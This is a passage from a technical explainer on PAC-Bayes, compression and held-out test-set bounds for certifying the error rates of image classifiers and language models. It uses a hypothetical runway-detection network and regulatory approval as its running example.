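The second step fails if the prior depends on the training images, which is why the developers must fix it without them.

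On the right-hand side, the KL divergence grows as training moves the posterior further from the prior, and for neural networks it is usually by far the largest term. The logarithmic term grows as the required confidence rises. It is 9.4 for 100,000 images and δ = 0.05, and lowering δ to one in a million would add only 10.8. The sum of the two terms is divided by n, the number of training images.

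The left-hand side matters most for a system that rarely errs. If the training error is zero, kl(0, p) is −ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly p for small p. The limit on the true error is then about equal to the right-hand side, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give the square root of half the right-hand side. If the right-hand side is 0.001, the limit is 0.1% using kl and 2.2% using Hoeffding's inequality.

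### A budget of 91 nats

Suppose the runway network, with suitable noise in its weights, makes no errors on its 100,000 training images, and suppose these images are independent. To certify a true error of 0.001 at 95% confidence, the developers need

KL(Q‖P) ≤ 100,000 × kl(0, 0.001) − ln(2√100,000 / 0.05) = 100.05 − 9.45 ≈ 91 nats.

That is about 131 bits, the size of 16 characters of plain text. Spread over 25 million parameters, it allows one bit for every 190,000 of them. (A bound for one compressed network can avoid the factor 2√n, which raises the budget to about 140 bits.)

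A typical choice of prior and posterior shows how far this allows training to move the weights. The prior is the network's random starting weights plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the posterior is the trained weights plus the same noise. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2σ². A budget of 91 nats limits that distance to 13.5σ. If all 25 million weights move equally far, each can move by only 0.0027σ, although the noise shifts each weight by about σ. Alternatively, seven weights could move by 5σ each if the rest stayed fixed.

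The developers can let the weights lie further from the prior mean by choosing a larger σ, but the network must then classify the training images correctly with more noise in its weights. Errors quickly reduce the KL divergence that the bound allows. With 20 errors in 100,000 images, the 0.02% from the earlier example, the limit falls from 91 to 38 nats.

Sample compression bounds are just as restrictive. Under a standard one, the developers would need a network that their procedure could reproduce from 9 of the 100,000 images and that was right on all the others. Sharper theorems for particular training methods allow more images.

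### Priors learned from data

Most of the KL divergence arises because the prior is centred on random weights, which contain no information about runways. The developers can improve the prior by first training on some of the images and centring it on the resulting weights. They then continue training and compute the bound on the remaining images. The KL divergence now measures only how much the second stage changed the network. As Madras and colleagues note, the images used to build the prior must be separate from those used to compute the bound, unless the bound accounts for the overlap.

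The drawback is a smaller n. The table gives the KL budget for the runway requirement, assuming the network makes no errors on the images left for the bound.

| Images used for the prior | Images left for the bound | KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 91 nats |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 41 nats |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 11 nats |
| 92,000 | 8,000 | none |

The first stage leaves fewer images for computing the bound, but it can reduce the KL divergence by a much larger proportion. A network already trained on 80,000 runway images may need only a slight adjustment in the second stage. If it needs none, the KL divergence is zero and the remaining images serve as a held-out test set.

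### Certificates for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy produced the first such results for networks with many more parameters than training images. They reduced MNIST to two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and trained networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images. They then added noise to the weights and trained again to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself, adjusting each weight and its noise level. They centred the prior on the random starting weights. They estimated the average training error from 150,000 networks drawn from the posterior and allowed for the small uncertainty in this estimate.

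The bounds on the randomised networks' error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, with 96.5% confidence. These networks had measured test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. The original networks, which the bounds did not cover, had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%. The smallest KL divergence was 5,144 nats, more than 50 times the runway budget.

These results were loose, but they avoided two faults of the uniform convergence bounds. First, increasing the number of parameters from 471,000 to 2.4 million raised the bound only from 16.1% to 22.3%. Second, the bound was useful when the network had learned something but became vacuous, as it should, when Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, which it could only memorise. The KL divergence in that case rose to about 201,000 nats.

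For larger networks, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, combined a bound based on compressed size with existing compression software. They reported the first non-vacuous guarantees for realistic networks on ImageNet, and these guarantees apply to the compressed networks. They also found networks that overfit more take more bits to describe.

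A non-vacuous bound is a low standard on ImageNet, however, because random guessing among its thousand categories is wrong 99.9% of the time. Suppose a compressed network occupies 400 kilobytes and misclassifies 40% of the 1.28 million training images. The kl bound limits its true error to about 98%, which is non-vacuous but of no practical use.

Two later methods brought the certificates much closer to the test error. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2021) developed training for randomised networks in which each weight has an adjustable mean and noise level. *PAC-Bayes compression bounds so tight that they can explain generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) restricted training to a small subspace of the possible weights, rounded the resulting numbers and used a prior that favours short descriptions.

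Bazinet and colleagues have since applied both approaches with priors learned from data. They used Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' software for the randomised networks. For the compressed ones, they used a later variant of Lotfi and colleagues' method, which adds a small trainable adapter to a network already trained on part of the data. The values below are averages over five runs, and each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

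| Data | Certified network | Training data used for the prior | Cost of the later change | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | randomised | 20% | 4.7 nats | 2.28% | 0.82% |
| MNIST | compressed | 20% | 0.04 kilobytes | 2.45% | 0.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | randomised | 60 or 70% | 1.6 nats | 14.04% | 11.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | compressed | 50% | 0.03 kilobytes | 20.15% | 14.95% |

The certificates are far lower than Dziugaite and Roy's, even though this MNIST task has ten classes and is harder than theirs. But the learned priors account for much of the improvement. A divergence of 1.6 nats means the second stage of training changed almost nothing. Bazinet and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the compression bound was lowest with adapters so small that the network improved little, if at all, on its first stage. The certificate for such a network is close to a test of a finished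 model on unseen data.

Both adapters are small, but they would still be too large for the runway network. They take about 320 and 240 bits, whereas a compressed network is limited to about 140 bits even with all 100,000 images.

### The certified network and the deployed one

An aircraft manufacturer would probably want to install the original network, because it is the most accurate and always gives the same answer to the same image, but the certificates described so far do not cover that network. Leblanc and Germain (2025) point out in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* that classical PAC-Bayes guarantees bound only an expected error and do not apply to any single model.

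The average true error over Q only loosely limits the error of individual networks. If the average is at most 0.1%, then at most a tenth of the networks drawn from Q can have a true error above 1%. The network at the centre of Q, which has the trained weights without noise, could be one of these. It usually has a lower error than the average, as it did in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, but their theorem does not guarantee this.

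If the question has only two answers, the developers could let all the networks in Q vote on each image. The majority can be wrong only if at least half of Q is wrong, so the vote's true error is at most twice the average true error across Q. This gives a fixed classifier but doubles the bound, and the aircraft would have to run many networks instead of one. Leblanc and Germain's approach needs no extra data. According to Bazinet and colleagues, it cannot handle randomised neural networks with more than two classes, but this would not affect the runway network.

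Compression has a similar problem. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) object that there is generally no control over how far the compressed network departs from the original, so a tight bound for the compressed network need not be informative about the original. They offer a bound that applies directly to the original.

Than and Phan's method divides the input space into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a term computed from those counts. They evaluated it on 30 published ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. When they placed the centres of the regions at random, the added term was 36.65 percentage points. For ResNet-50, which had a training error of 13.1%, the bound was 49.8% and the test error was 23.9%. For a large vision transformer with a training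 error of 3.5%, the bound was 40.1% and the test error was 20.3%. Using the ImageNet validation images, which are extra data, to help place the centres lowered the transformer's bound to 30.0%.

The theorem behind these results cannot be correct as stated. The added term depends only on the images and the regions, so it has the same value for every network. A program that stored all the training images with their labels and answered wrongly on everything else would have a training error of zero. The theorem would therefore bound its true error at 36.65%, when it would really be close to 100%.

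Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random labels. It had a training error of 4.8% and was wrong on 99.9% of held-out images. Random labels do not change how many images fall in each region, so the same formula would give an upper bound of about 41% on its error.

The mistake appears to be in the theorem's proof, which conditions on the trained network and then continues to treat the training images as independent draws. That would be valid for a network fixed in advance, but this one was trained to fit those same images. Until someone repairs the proof, a regulator should not accept these numbers as certificates. Bazinet and colleagues, who include the bound as a baseline, criticise it only for being loose. In their experiments it bounded the error at 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90% error.

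### Carrying a certificate over from a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues take a safer route to the original network. They first certify a surrogate, which can be a compressed or randomised network, and then measure how often the two give different answers. If the original is wrong on an image where the surrogate is right, they must disagree there. Therefore

true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

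The rate of disagreement on future images is unknown, but it is easy to estimate because it does not depend on the correct answers. The developers run both networks on new, unlabelled images, count the disagreements and compute an upper confidence limit. These images must come from the same distribution as the future images, and in the basic version neither network may have been trained on them. The probability that at least one of the two limits fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

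This argument does not depend on how the developers built or trained the original network. In the experiments, the original networks were a small image network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset, about 10,000 images, to measure disagreement.

| Data | Surrogate | Certificate for the surrogate | Certificate for the original | Test error of the original |
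|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | compressed | 2.45% | 3.45% | 0.50% |
| MNIST | randomised | 2.28% | 4.83% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | compressed | 20.15% | 35.06% | 5.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | randomised | 14.04% | 28.13% | 5.84% |

The original network is more accurate than its surrogate in every row, yet its certificate is worse. More data would only partly correct this. If the surrogate errs more often than the original, the rate at which the two disagree must be at least the difference between their error rates. The certificate for the original therefore cannot fall below the surrogate's true error plus that difference. On CIFAR-10 this minimum is about 24% for the compressed surrogate and 17% for the randomised one, taking the test errors as the true errors. The method works well only if the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the original.

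Sample compression gave mixed results as a source of surrogates. Pick-To-Learn, a method that builds up a small set of training images, led to certificates for the original of 3.9% on MNIST and 57.1% on CIFAR-10. The best certificates, 1.8% and 17.4%, came from training a surrogate on a random subset of the images and testing it on the rest. The limit on this surrogate's error needs no complexity penalty because it comes from held-out testing.

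For the runway network, the surrogate's error and the disagreement together could not exceed the permitted 0.1%. If the developers allowed 0.05% for each and split the failure probability equally, they would need about 7,400 independent unlabelled images with no disagreements, which seems feasible. The surrogate would be the difficult part, because its KL budget would fall from 91 nats to 40 even if it made no errors on all 100,000 training images. If the developers could label the 7,400 images, they could test the original network on them directly.

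The disagreement bound may be more useful for the narrower task of bounding the error added by rounding a network's weights. Developers often round weights to fewer binary digits so that the network runs on smaller hardware, and the network on the aircraft may then differ from the one they tested. For text classifiers rounded to 4 bits per weight, Bazinet and colleagues obtained bounds of about 2 percentage points on the added error. The runway developers would need a much smaller bound. To show with 95% confidence that rounding adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the true error, they would need about 30,000 independent images on which the two versions never disagree, but the images would not need labels.

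## Bounds for language models

A language model reads some text and assigns every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It usually has no single right answer to give, unlike an image classifier, which is right or wrong about each image. Most bounds for language models therefore limit how badly a model predicts text, and only a few limit how often it gets a task wrong.

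### Bits per token

If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10 bits. Averaging over a text gives the loss in bits per token, which the papers call "bits per dimension".

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that assigns them all equal probability has a loss of log₂ 50,257, or 15.62 bits, per token on any text. Researchers usually call a bound for a language model non-vacuous if it is below this figure. This is a low standard, because a bound of 12 bits per token would meet it, and that is the loss from choosing among 4,096 equally likely tokens.

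Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a limited range, and this loss has no upper limit because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing the model's probabilities with uniform guessing. With V tokens in the vocabulary and a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the *smoothed* probability is

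(1 − α) p + α/V.

Smoothing mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over its vocabulary of V tokens, which is given weight α. Each token's probability is then at least α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). The earlier bound with unequal shares of δ then applies, with its added term multiplied by Δ, the width of the range of possible losses. The bound covers only the smoothed model. For GPT-2, α = 0.01 hardly changes the predictions but makes Δ about 22 bits. Setting α = 0.5 reduces Δ to 15.6 bits but can add one bit to the loss on each token.

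The n examples must also be independent, and tokens are not, because each depends on the ones before it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore counted whole documents as examples and averaged the loss within each one.

### From documents to tokens

When each document counts as one example, n is so small that a non-vacuous bound requires a model with a very short description. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, by adjusting only a short list of numbers from which a fixed formula computes the changes to the weights. Their bound of 12.12 bits was the first non-vacuous one for a large language model. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same network trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 4.35 bits but a bound of 70.76 bits.

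Seven months later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead. When a text is revealed one token at a time, the text so far determines the expected loss on the next token. The actual loss differs from this expectation by an amount that averages zero, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. The running total of these differences is a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for sums of independent errors.

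This raised n to 9 billion for the OpenWebText dataset and 1.2 trillion for the Amber dataset. It was now enough to compress an existing model by rounding its weights. For LLaMA2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, rounding to 2 bits per weight gave a bound of 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The model's most likely token was wrong at most 47.5% of the time. These models write good text, so the bounds finally covered models that people might use.

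However, the theorem covers only the contexts that occur in the data. It bounds the average loss if a new next token were drawn after each of those contexts, whereas a user's conversation with a product will nearly always be a new context. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often so uncertain that a model can't do well by memorising. They also estimated this average loss for several sizes of GPT-2 and found that it correlated closely with performance on other tasks. The theorem suits antibody design better, because biologists start from known sequences and ask a model which changes to make. For that task, a model with 94 million parameters had a bound of 1.62 bits, against 4.86 for guessing.

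The same paper includes a more demanding baseline than uniform guessing. A table of token frequencies, which ignores context, had a bound of 11.3 bits on OpenWebText. Adding the previous token lowered the bound to 10.5 bits, and GPT-2 Small with rounded weights reached 7.6. The bound for GPT-2 Small shows that it learned much more than token frequencies, which a bound of 12 or 14 bits would not show.

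### Whether larger models have tighter bounds

| Model | Method | Parameters | Bound, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | short list of trained numbers, documents | 124 million | 12.12 |
| GPT-2 | short list of trained numbers, documents | 458 million | 11.95 |
| GPT-2 | short list of trained numbers, documents | 849 million | 12.01 |
| GPT-2 | rounded weights, tokens | 124 million | 7.61 |
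| GPT-2 | rounded weights, tokens | 774 million | 10.47 |
| LLaMA2 | rounded weights, tokens | 7 billion | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2 | rounded weights, tokens | 70 billion | 6.39 |

In the document-level experiments, larger models had slightly better bounds on the same training data. Lotfi and colleagues concluded that larger models find simpler descriptions of the data, but said the mechanism is unclear. The improvement was at most 0.17 bits, and the bounds did not improve steadily with model size. The researchers tuned the larger models less, so better bounds may exist.

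In the token-level results, by contrast, larger models have looser bounds, because using a fixed number of bits per weight makes a model's compressed size grow in proportion to its number of weights. For LLaMA2-7B, 14 billion bits spread over 1.2 trillion tokens add about 6 percentage points to the bound on the rate of wrong predictions. For the 70-billion version, compressed size adds about 20 points, which outweighs the model's better predictions on the training text. A larger model can have a tighter bound only if its compressed size grows slowly enough relative to the data.

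### Choosing a prompt

Developers often leave the model's weights unchanged and search for a good *prompt*, a written instruction that accompanies each input. The bound then has to account only for the choice of prompt, and a language model can supply the prior by assigning a probability to the prompt's text. A short, natural sentence takes few nats to encode. Madras and colleagues report that in 2023 Akinwande and colleagues used this method to obtain bounds that were often within a few percentage points of the test error, but with thousands of labelled examples. Madras and colleagues tried the method with 150 to 300 examples.

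The task was to classify online comments as hate speech or not, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automatic search looked for the prompt with the lowest error bound. When the prior had no information about the task, the search found "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", which had a complexity penalty of 44.5 nats and a bound of 88%. When the prior began with a sentence that stated the prompts were for hate speech detection, the search found "Is this hate speech?". This prompt had a penalty of only 17.4 nats and gave the best bound, 46.8% with 90% confidence. Its test error was 11.2%.

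An error bound of 46.8% is barely better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, and Madras and colleagues agree that it may not be low enough to be useful. The bound also may not strictly hold, because the standard theorem assumes n is fixed in advance, while the search tests promising prompts on more examples, which makes n depend on the results. The paper's new theorem either limits the average generalisation gap over possible training sets or holds with an unspecified constant probability for at least one prompt in a group. A regulator would need a stated δ and a limit for the particular prompt in the product.

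### Reasoning tasks with checkable answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the loss is already bounded. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives lower bounds on the accuracy of models trained this way.

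Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, first produces a "teacher". A "student" then learns to imitate the teacher. The student differs from the original Qwen model only through 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Describing these numbers takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The original Qwen weights add no bits because the prior treats them as given.

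A language model picks its tokens at random, so it may answer the same problem correctly one time and wrongly the next. Zhu and colleagues draw all the random numbers before the model runs, which makes its answer a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the weights. The union bound then applies as usual. They estimate accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 training problems.

The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million problems in each. At 95% confidence, the limits were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The limits are much closer to measured performance than most earlier bounds for language models. They apply to the students, which kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

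Two assumptions need checking before anyone relies on these numbers. The first is that the prior does not depend on the problems. Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, and the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024. If Qwen's developers trained it on those problems and their solutions, the prior depends on the data and the theorem no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. (The LLaMA2 bounds avoid the difficulty because their descriptions include every weight, so it doesn't matter what data shaped them.)

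Second, the 2.5 million database queries may not be independent. They concern only 16,583 databases, about 150 queries each, so they resemble runway images from the same landing approach. If a new user brings a new database, the number of independent examples is closer to the number of databases than to the number of queries. With n = 16,583, the main penalty in the bound would rise from about 4 percentage points to about 46.

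### Sparse Semantic Dimension

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a bound without compressing the model's weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of the language model as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For GPT-2 Small, the dictionary has 24,576 features, and the reconstruction uses at most 64 at a time. The features that occur when the model runs on some calibration text form the *pool*. A proxy model replaces the layer's activity with a reconstruction from the pool. The bound depends on how many pools of that size are possible.

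With 200,000 tokens of calibration text, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. With 32,000 tokens, or about 1,000 short sequences, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. Both bounds use another 70,000 sequences to measure the loss. The reported figures imply the following terms, in bits per token.

| Term in the bound | 200,000 calibration tokens | 32,000 calibration tokens |
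|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of the proxy | 7.37 | 7.37 |
| Measured difference between GPT-2 and the proxy | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Penalty for features outside the pool | 0.20 | 5.47 |
| Penalty for the choice of pool | 6.96 | 6.96 |
| Allowance for sampling error in the difference | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 14.84 | 20.11 |

The 7.37 bits are the loss of the proxy, not of GPT-2. This loss is computed with heavy smoothing (α = 0.5), which spreads half of the probability at every step evenly over the vocabulary. The total is an upper bound on the loss of GPT-2 with the same smoothing.

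Most of the penalty for the choice of pool comes from a loose upper limit rather than from sparsity. The larger pool contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, so choosing it amounts to choosing 177 features to leave out. The logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,050, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replace it with a simpler upper limit of about 24,600. With the actual logarithm, the same theorem gives a bound of about 9.3 bits. Even with 32,000 calibration tokens, the bound is about 15.3 bits, which is slightly better than guessing.

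The other large penalty in the second column is also pessimistic. About 33% of sequences used a feature outside the smaller pool. The proof assumes the worst possible loss on all of them, but the proxy's measured loss was 7.37 bits with either pool.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also report a bound of 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing, and conclude that the larger model is easier to compress. But Gemma's penalty is smaller because its dictionary has only 16,384 features, a size chosen by the people who trained the autoencoder.

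The proof assumes that the language model and the autoencoder were fixed before the evaluation text was drawn. This assumption could fail if either was trained on the same web pages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also omit the sampling error in the share of sequences with features outside the pool. Correcting this would add only about 0.1 bits, too little to make the 14.84-bit bound vacuous.

They also suggest counting active features while the model runs, to warn of unfamiliar input. GPT-2 activated an average of 52 features on English and 79 on random tokens. But it would never have triggered their example alarm at 500 features, since its highest count on random tokens was 419.

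### Explaining a model and certifying a product

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. For GPT-2 Small with the same smoothing, it would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss, compared with about 7 bits for their own bound. They prefer theirs because it relates generalisation to the model's internal structure, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use.

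For scientific explanation, a bound's complexity term matters more than its total value, because researchers can see what changes it. For instance, Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence and found that the bounds became worse, which suggests that the original models had learned something from word order. They also trained models on number sequences and found that, as they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost memorised random sequences much faster than sequences with a pattern. Such findings help explain why language models do more than repeat their training data, even if the bounds are loose.

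An applicant seeks approval for a particular model, and the regulator wants the tightest valid limit on that model's errors, whatever the reason for its performance. A second theorem from Zhu and colleagues covers problems from a new distribution. It requires fresh problems with checkable answers and has no penalty for complexity. With 4,096 such problems and 64 answers to each, its lower bound on accuracy would be about 2.4 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The theorem would also apply to the stronger teacher. A compression bound is more attractive if fresh problems are scarce, because it uses the whole training set.

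### Token loss and harmful output

A regulator can learn very little about harm from a bound on bits per token. The loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, while harm comes from what the model writes. Accurately predicting abusive posts or instructions for building a weapon lowers a model's loss. Lotfi and colleagues caution that bounds may not capture aspects such as bias.

A regulator who chose between versions of a model by their bounds could pick the less safe one. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the originals, because fine-tuning for dialogue made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during the same stage, so the version with the tighter bound would lack that training.

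Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose GPT-2's loss, smoothed with α = 0.5, rose from its lowest to its highest possible value on every token in one document out of 10,000. Its average loss would increase by less than 0.002 bits, whereas the bounds above are loose by whole bits.

Task reward is closer to what a regulator needs, but it covers only the task being measured. A program can pass its tests and still have a security hole. High accuracy on mathematics problems does not limit how often the same model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

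A more useful loss would be 1 if a reply is harmful under a fixed written standard and 0 otherwise, for requests drawn from a stated distribution. The true error is then the share of harmful replies. This loss needs no smoothing, and Zhu and colleagues' theorem already allows it, because the reward in the bound can differ from the one used in training. If harm can build up over several messages, the loss should cover whole conversations.

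Even if developers found no harmful replies to any of the training requests, the kl form of the bound, with the description lengths and data sets of Zhu and colleagues, would give upper limits of 0.2% to 1.2% on the rate of harmful replies. These are above the runway requirement of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.2%, a service that answers 10 million requests a day could produce 20,000 harmful replies a day.

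A program can check a sum, but people or another model must judge whether a reply is harmful, and the theorem limits only the rate at which those judges object. If they miss a fifth of the harmful replies, a limit of 0.1% on objections means a limit of 0.125% on harmful replies. The hate speech classifier from Madras and colleagues could serve as such a judge, but then the rate at which it misses hate speech would need its own bound.

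Harmful replies also differ in severity. Scoring each reply between 0 and 1 could give more weight to the serious ones, but the average score might still hide a few disasters. Prompt Risk Control instead uses separate validation data to put an upper bound on a chosen risk measure, such as the loss that only 5% of cases exceed. For the gravest harms, even 5% is far too many, and a separate limit on how often they occur would be more informative.

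## Held-out testing as a bound of its own

The runway developers kept 20,000 labelled images out of training, so they can use the network's results on those images to calculate an upper limit on its true error, with no penalty for how training chose the network. This limit, called a *test-set bound*, depends only on the number of images, the number of errors and the required confidence, so a network a thousand times larger with the same number of errors would have the same limit. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), a low error on held-out data guarantees a low true error whatever the network's capacity or Rademacher complexity.

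### The exact limit

If a network's true error is p and the n test images are independent, the probability that it errs on k of them or fewer is

Bin(n, k, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of n. The upper limit on the true error is the largest p for which this probability is at least δ. With any higher true error, the chance of so few errors would be below δ. The limit is below the true error only if the test produced unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ.

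Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the limit essentially perfectly tight because, for any classifier with a large enough true error, that error exceeds the limit in a fraction δ of tests.

If the network makes no errors, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is just under ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, which gives the *rule of three*: after n cases without an error, the true error is at most 3/n. Meeting the runway requirement of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free images. With Hoeffding's inequality, it took about 1.5 million, because the inequality allows for the widest possible spread in the results, which occurs at a true error of 50%.

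Suppose the runway network makes 12 errors on its 20,000 images, an observed error of 0.06%. The table compares the exact limit with the limits from other formulas, all at 95% confidence.

| Formula | Limit after 12 errors | Most errors allowed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.088% | 13 |
| Exact binomial | 0.097% | 12 |
| kl form of the test-set bound | 0.113% | 10 |
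| PAC-Bayes theorem with a KL divergence of zero | 0.163% | 4 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.925% | none |

The network passes with the exact limit and fails with every valid alternative in the table. (All these figures treat the images as independent, although they come from only 200 landing approaches.)

The normal approximation gives a lower limit than the exact calculation, but it isn't a valid bound. A network with 13 errors would pass under the approximation, although its exact limit is 0.103%. Langford warns against the approximation because it fails worst when errors are rare. After a test without any errors, it gives a confidence interval that contains only an error rate of zero.

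Even the exact method can be misunderstood, because statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of failure at each end. After 12 errors, the upper end of that interval is 0.105%, so the network fails. The applicant and the regulator should therefore agree on the formula, the number of images and the permitted number of errors before the test.

The number of images also affects whether a good network passes. A network with a true error of 0.03% has a 99% chance of passing a test that allows up to 12 errors on 20,000 images, but only a 41% chance of passing one that allows no errors on 3,000. The two tests protect the public equally well against a network that is not good enough.

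### The same images in training or in a test

The developers could instead train on all 120,000 images and rely on a training-set bound. For a network that makes no training errors, this would raise the PAC-Bayes budget from 91 nats to about 110. The gain is about 29 bits, less than the 32 bits used to store a single parameter. If the developers keep 20,000 of the images as a test set, the bound has no complexity penalty and still allows 12 errors on those images.

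In one experiment, Langford trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on eight data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples each. Testing on a held-out 30% of the examples gave tighter limits on the error rate than a PAC-Bayes bound did, even when the PAC-Bayes bound used all the examples for training. The PAC-Bayes bound also covered only a randomised version of the classifier.

In another experiment, with decision trees, a training-set bound did better. It included a penalty for each tree based on the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made while building it. The bound was never vacuous, and on some of the smaller data sets it was lower than the bound from testing on a held-out 20% of the examples.

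Very small data sets favour training-set bounds because the model cannot learn from any example held out for testing. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied this in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using artificial tasks with 30 to 60 examples. Each task was to sort points on a line into two classes. To find out how tight each bound could become, they used 80,000 such tasks to train a neural network to produce classifiers with the lowest possible bounds.

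At 90% confidence, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the kl form of the test-set bound. The exact binomial limit, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was tighter still, but its classifier had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier at the same split. A regulator who needs the tighter proven limit would prefer the tested classifier, even though a developer who cares most about accuracy would choose the PAC-Bayes one.

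Foong and colleagues also found a reason in the proofs. They showed that even when training has not moved the posterior from the prior, a large family of PAC-Bayes theorems can at best match the kl form of the test-set bound, which is looser than the exact limit. In the runway table, the kl form gives 0.113% and the exact limit gives 0.097%.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) makes the best recent case for avoiding a held-out set. The judges are language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues trained very small adapters for existing judges, some of which take only 80 bits to describe. They compared PAC-Bayes certificates, computed from all the training examples, with kl test-set bounds computed with various shares of the examples held out. The certificates and errors below are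 for a judge with 1 billion parameters, at 95% confidence.

| Data set | Training examples | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test error | Held-out examples at which testing gave the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 39.4% | 20.4% | about 80 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 29.7% | 16.4% | about 130 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 31.6% | 28.7% | about 290 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 22.6% | 21.3% | the two stayed within 3 percentage points |

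The certificates are close to the test errors on the two larger data sets, which is impressive for a training-set bound, but on Egida a test on about 80 examples gave a tighter bound than a certificate computed from all 792. Using the exact binomial limit would tighten the test bounds a little more. Lamb and colleagues emphasise that labelled safety data are scarce and that holding some back leaves less for training. When they compared two ways to choose an adapter, though, the adapters chosen on a held-out tenth of the data had a slightly lower average test error, 20.9% against 21.7%.

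Lamb and colleagues also object that a test-set bound does not depend on complexity, so an adapter of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same limit if they make the same number of errors. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) similarly treats validation as very different from a generalisation bound, which should predict how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions. Both objections concern scientific explanation, but for an approval it is an advantage that the bound does not depend on complexity, because the applicant doesn't have to defend a prior, a compression scheme or a theory of why the network works.

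Avoiding a held-out set is worth considering when labels are very expensive, the trained part of the model has a short description, and a moderate limit on the error is good enough. These conditions rarely accompany a strict safety requirement. The data sets on which training-set bounds give a tighter limit than held-out testing are mostly too small to certify a low error rate by any method. With 60 examples and no errors, for instance, even the exact limit is 4.9%.

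The same problem arises with a large data set if the important cases are rare. If the runway developers have only 300 images of blocked runways and test the network on all of them without a miss, they can put an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. Moving those images into the training set might improve the network, but the developers would then have no direct evidence of the miss rate.

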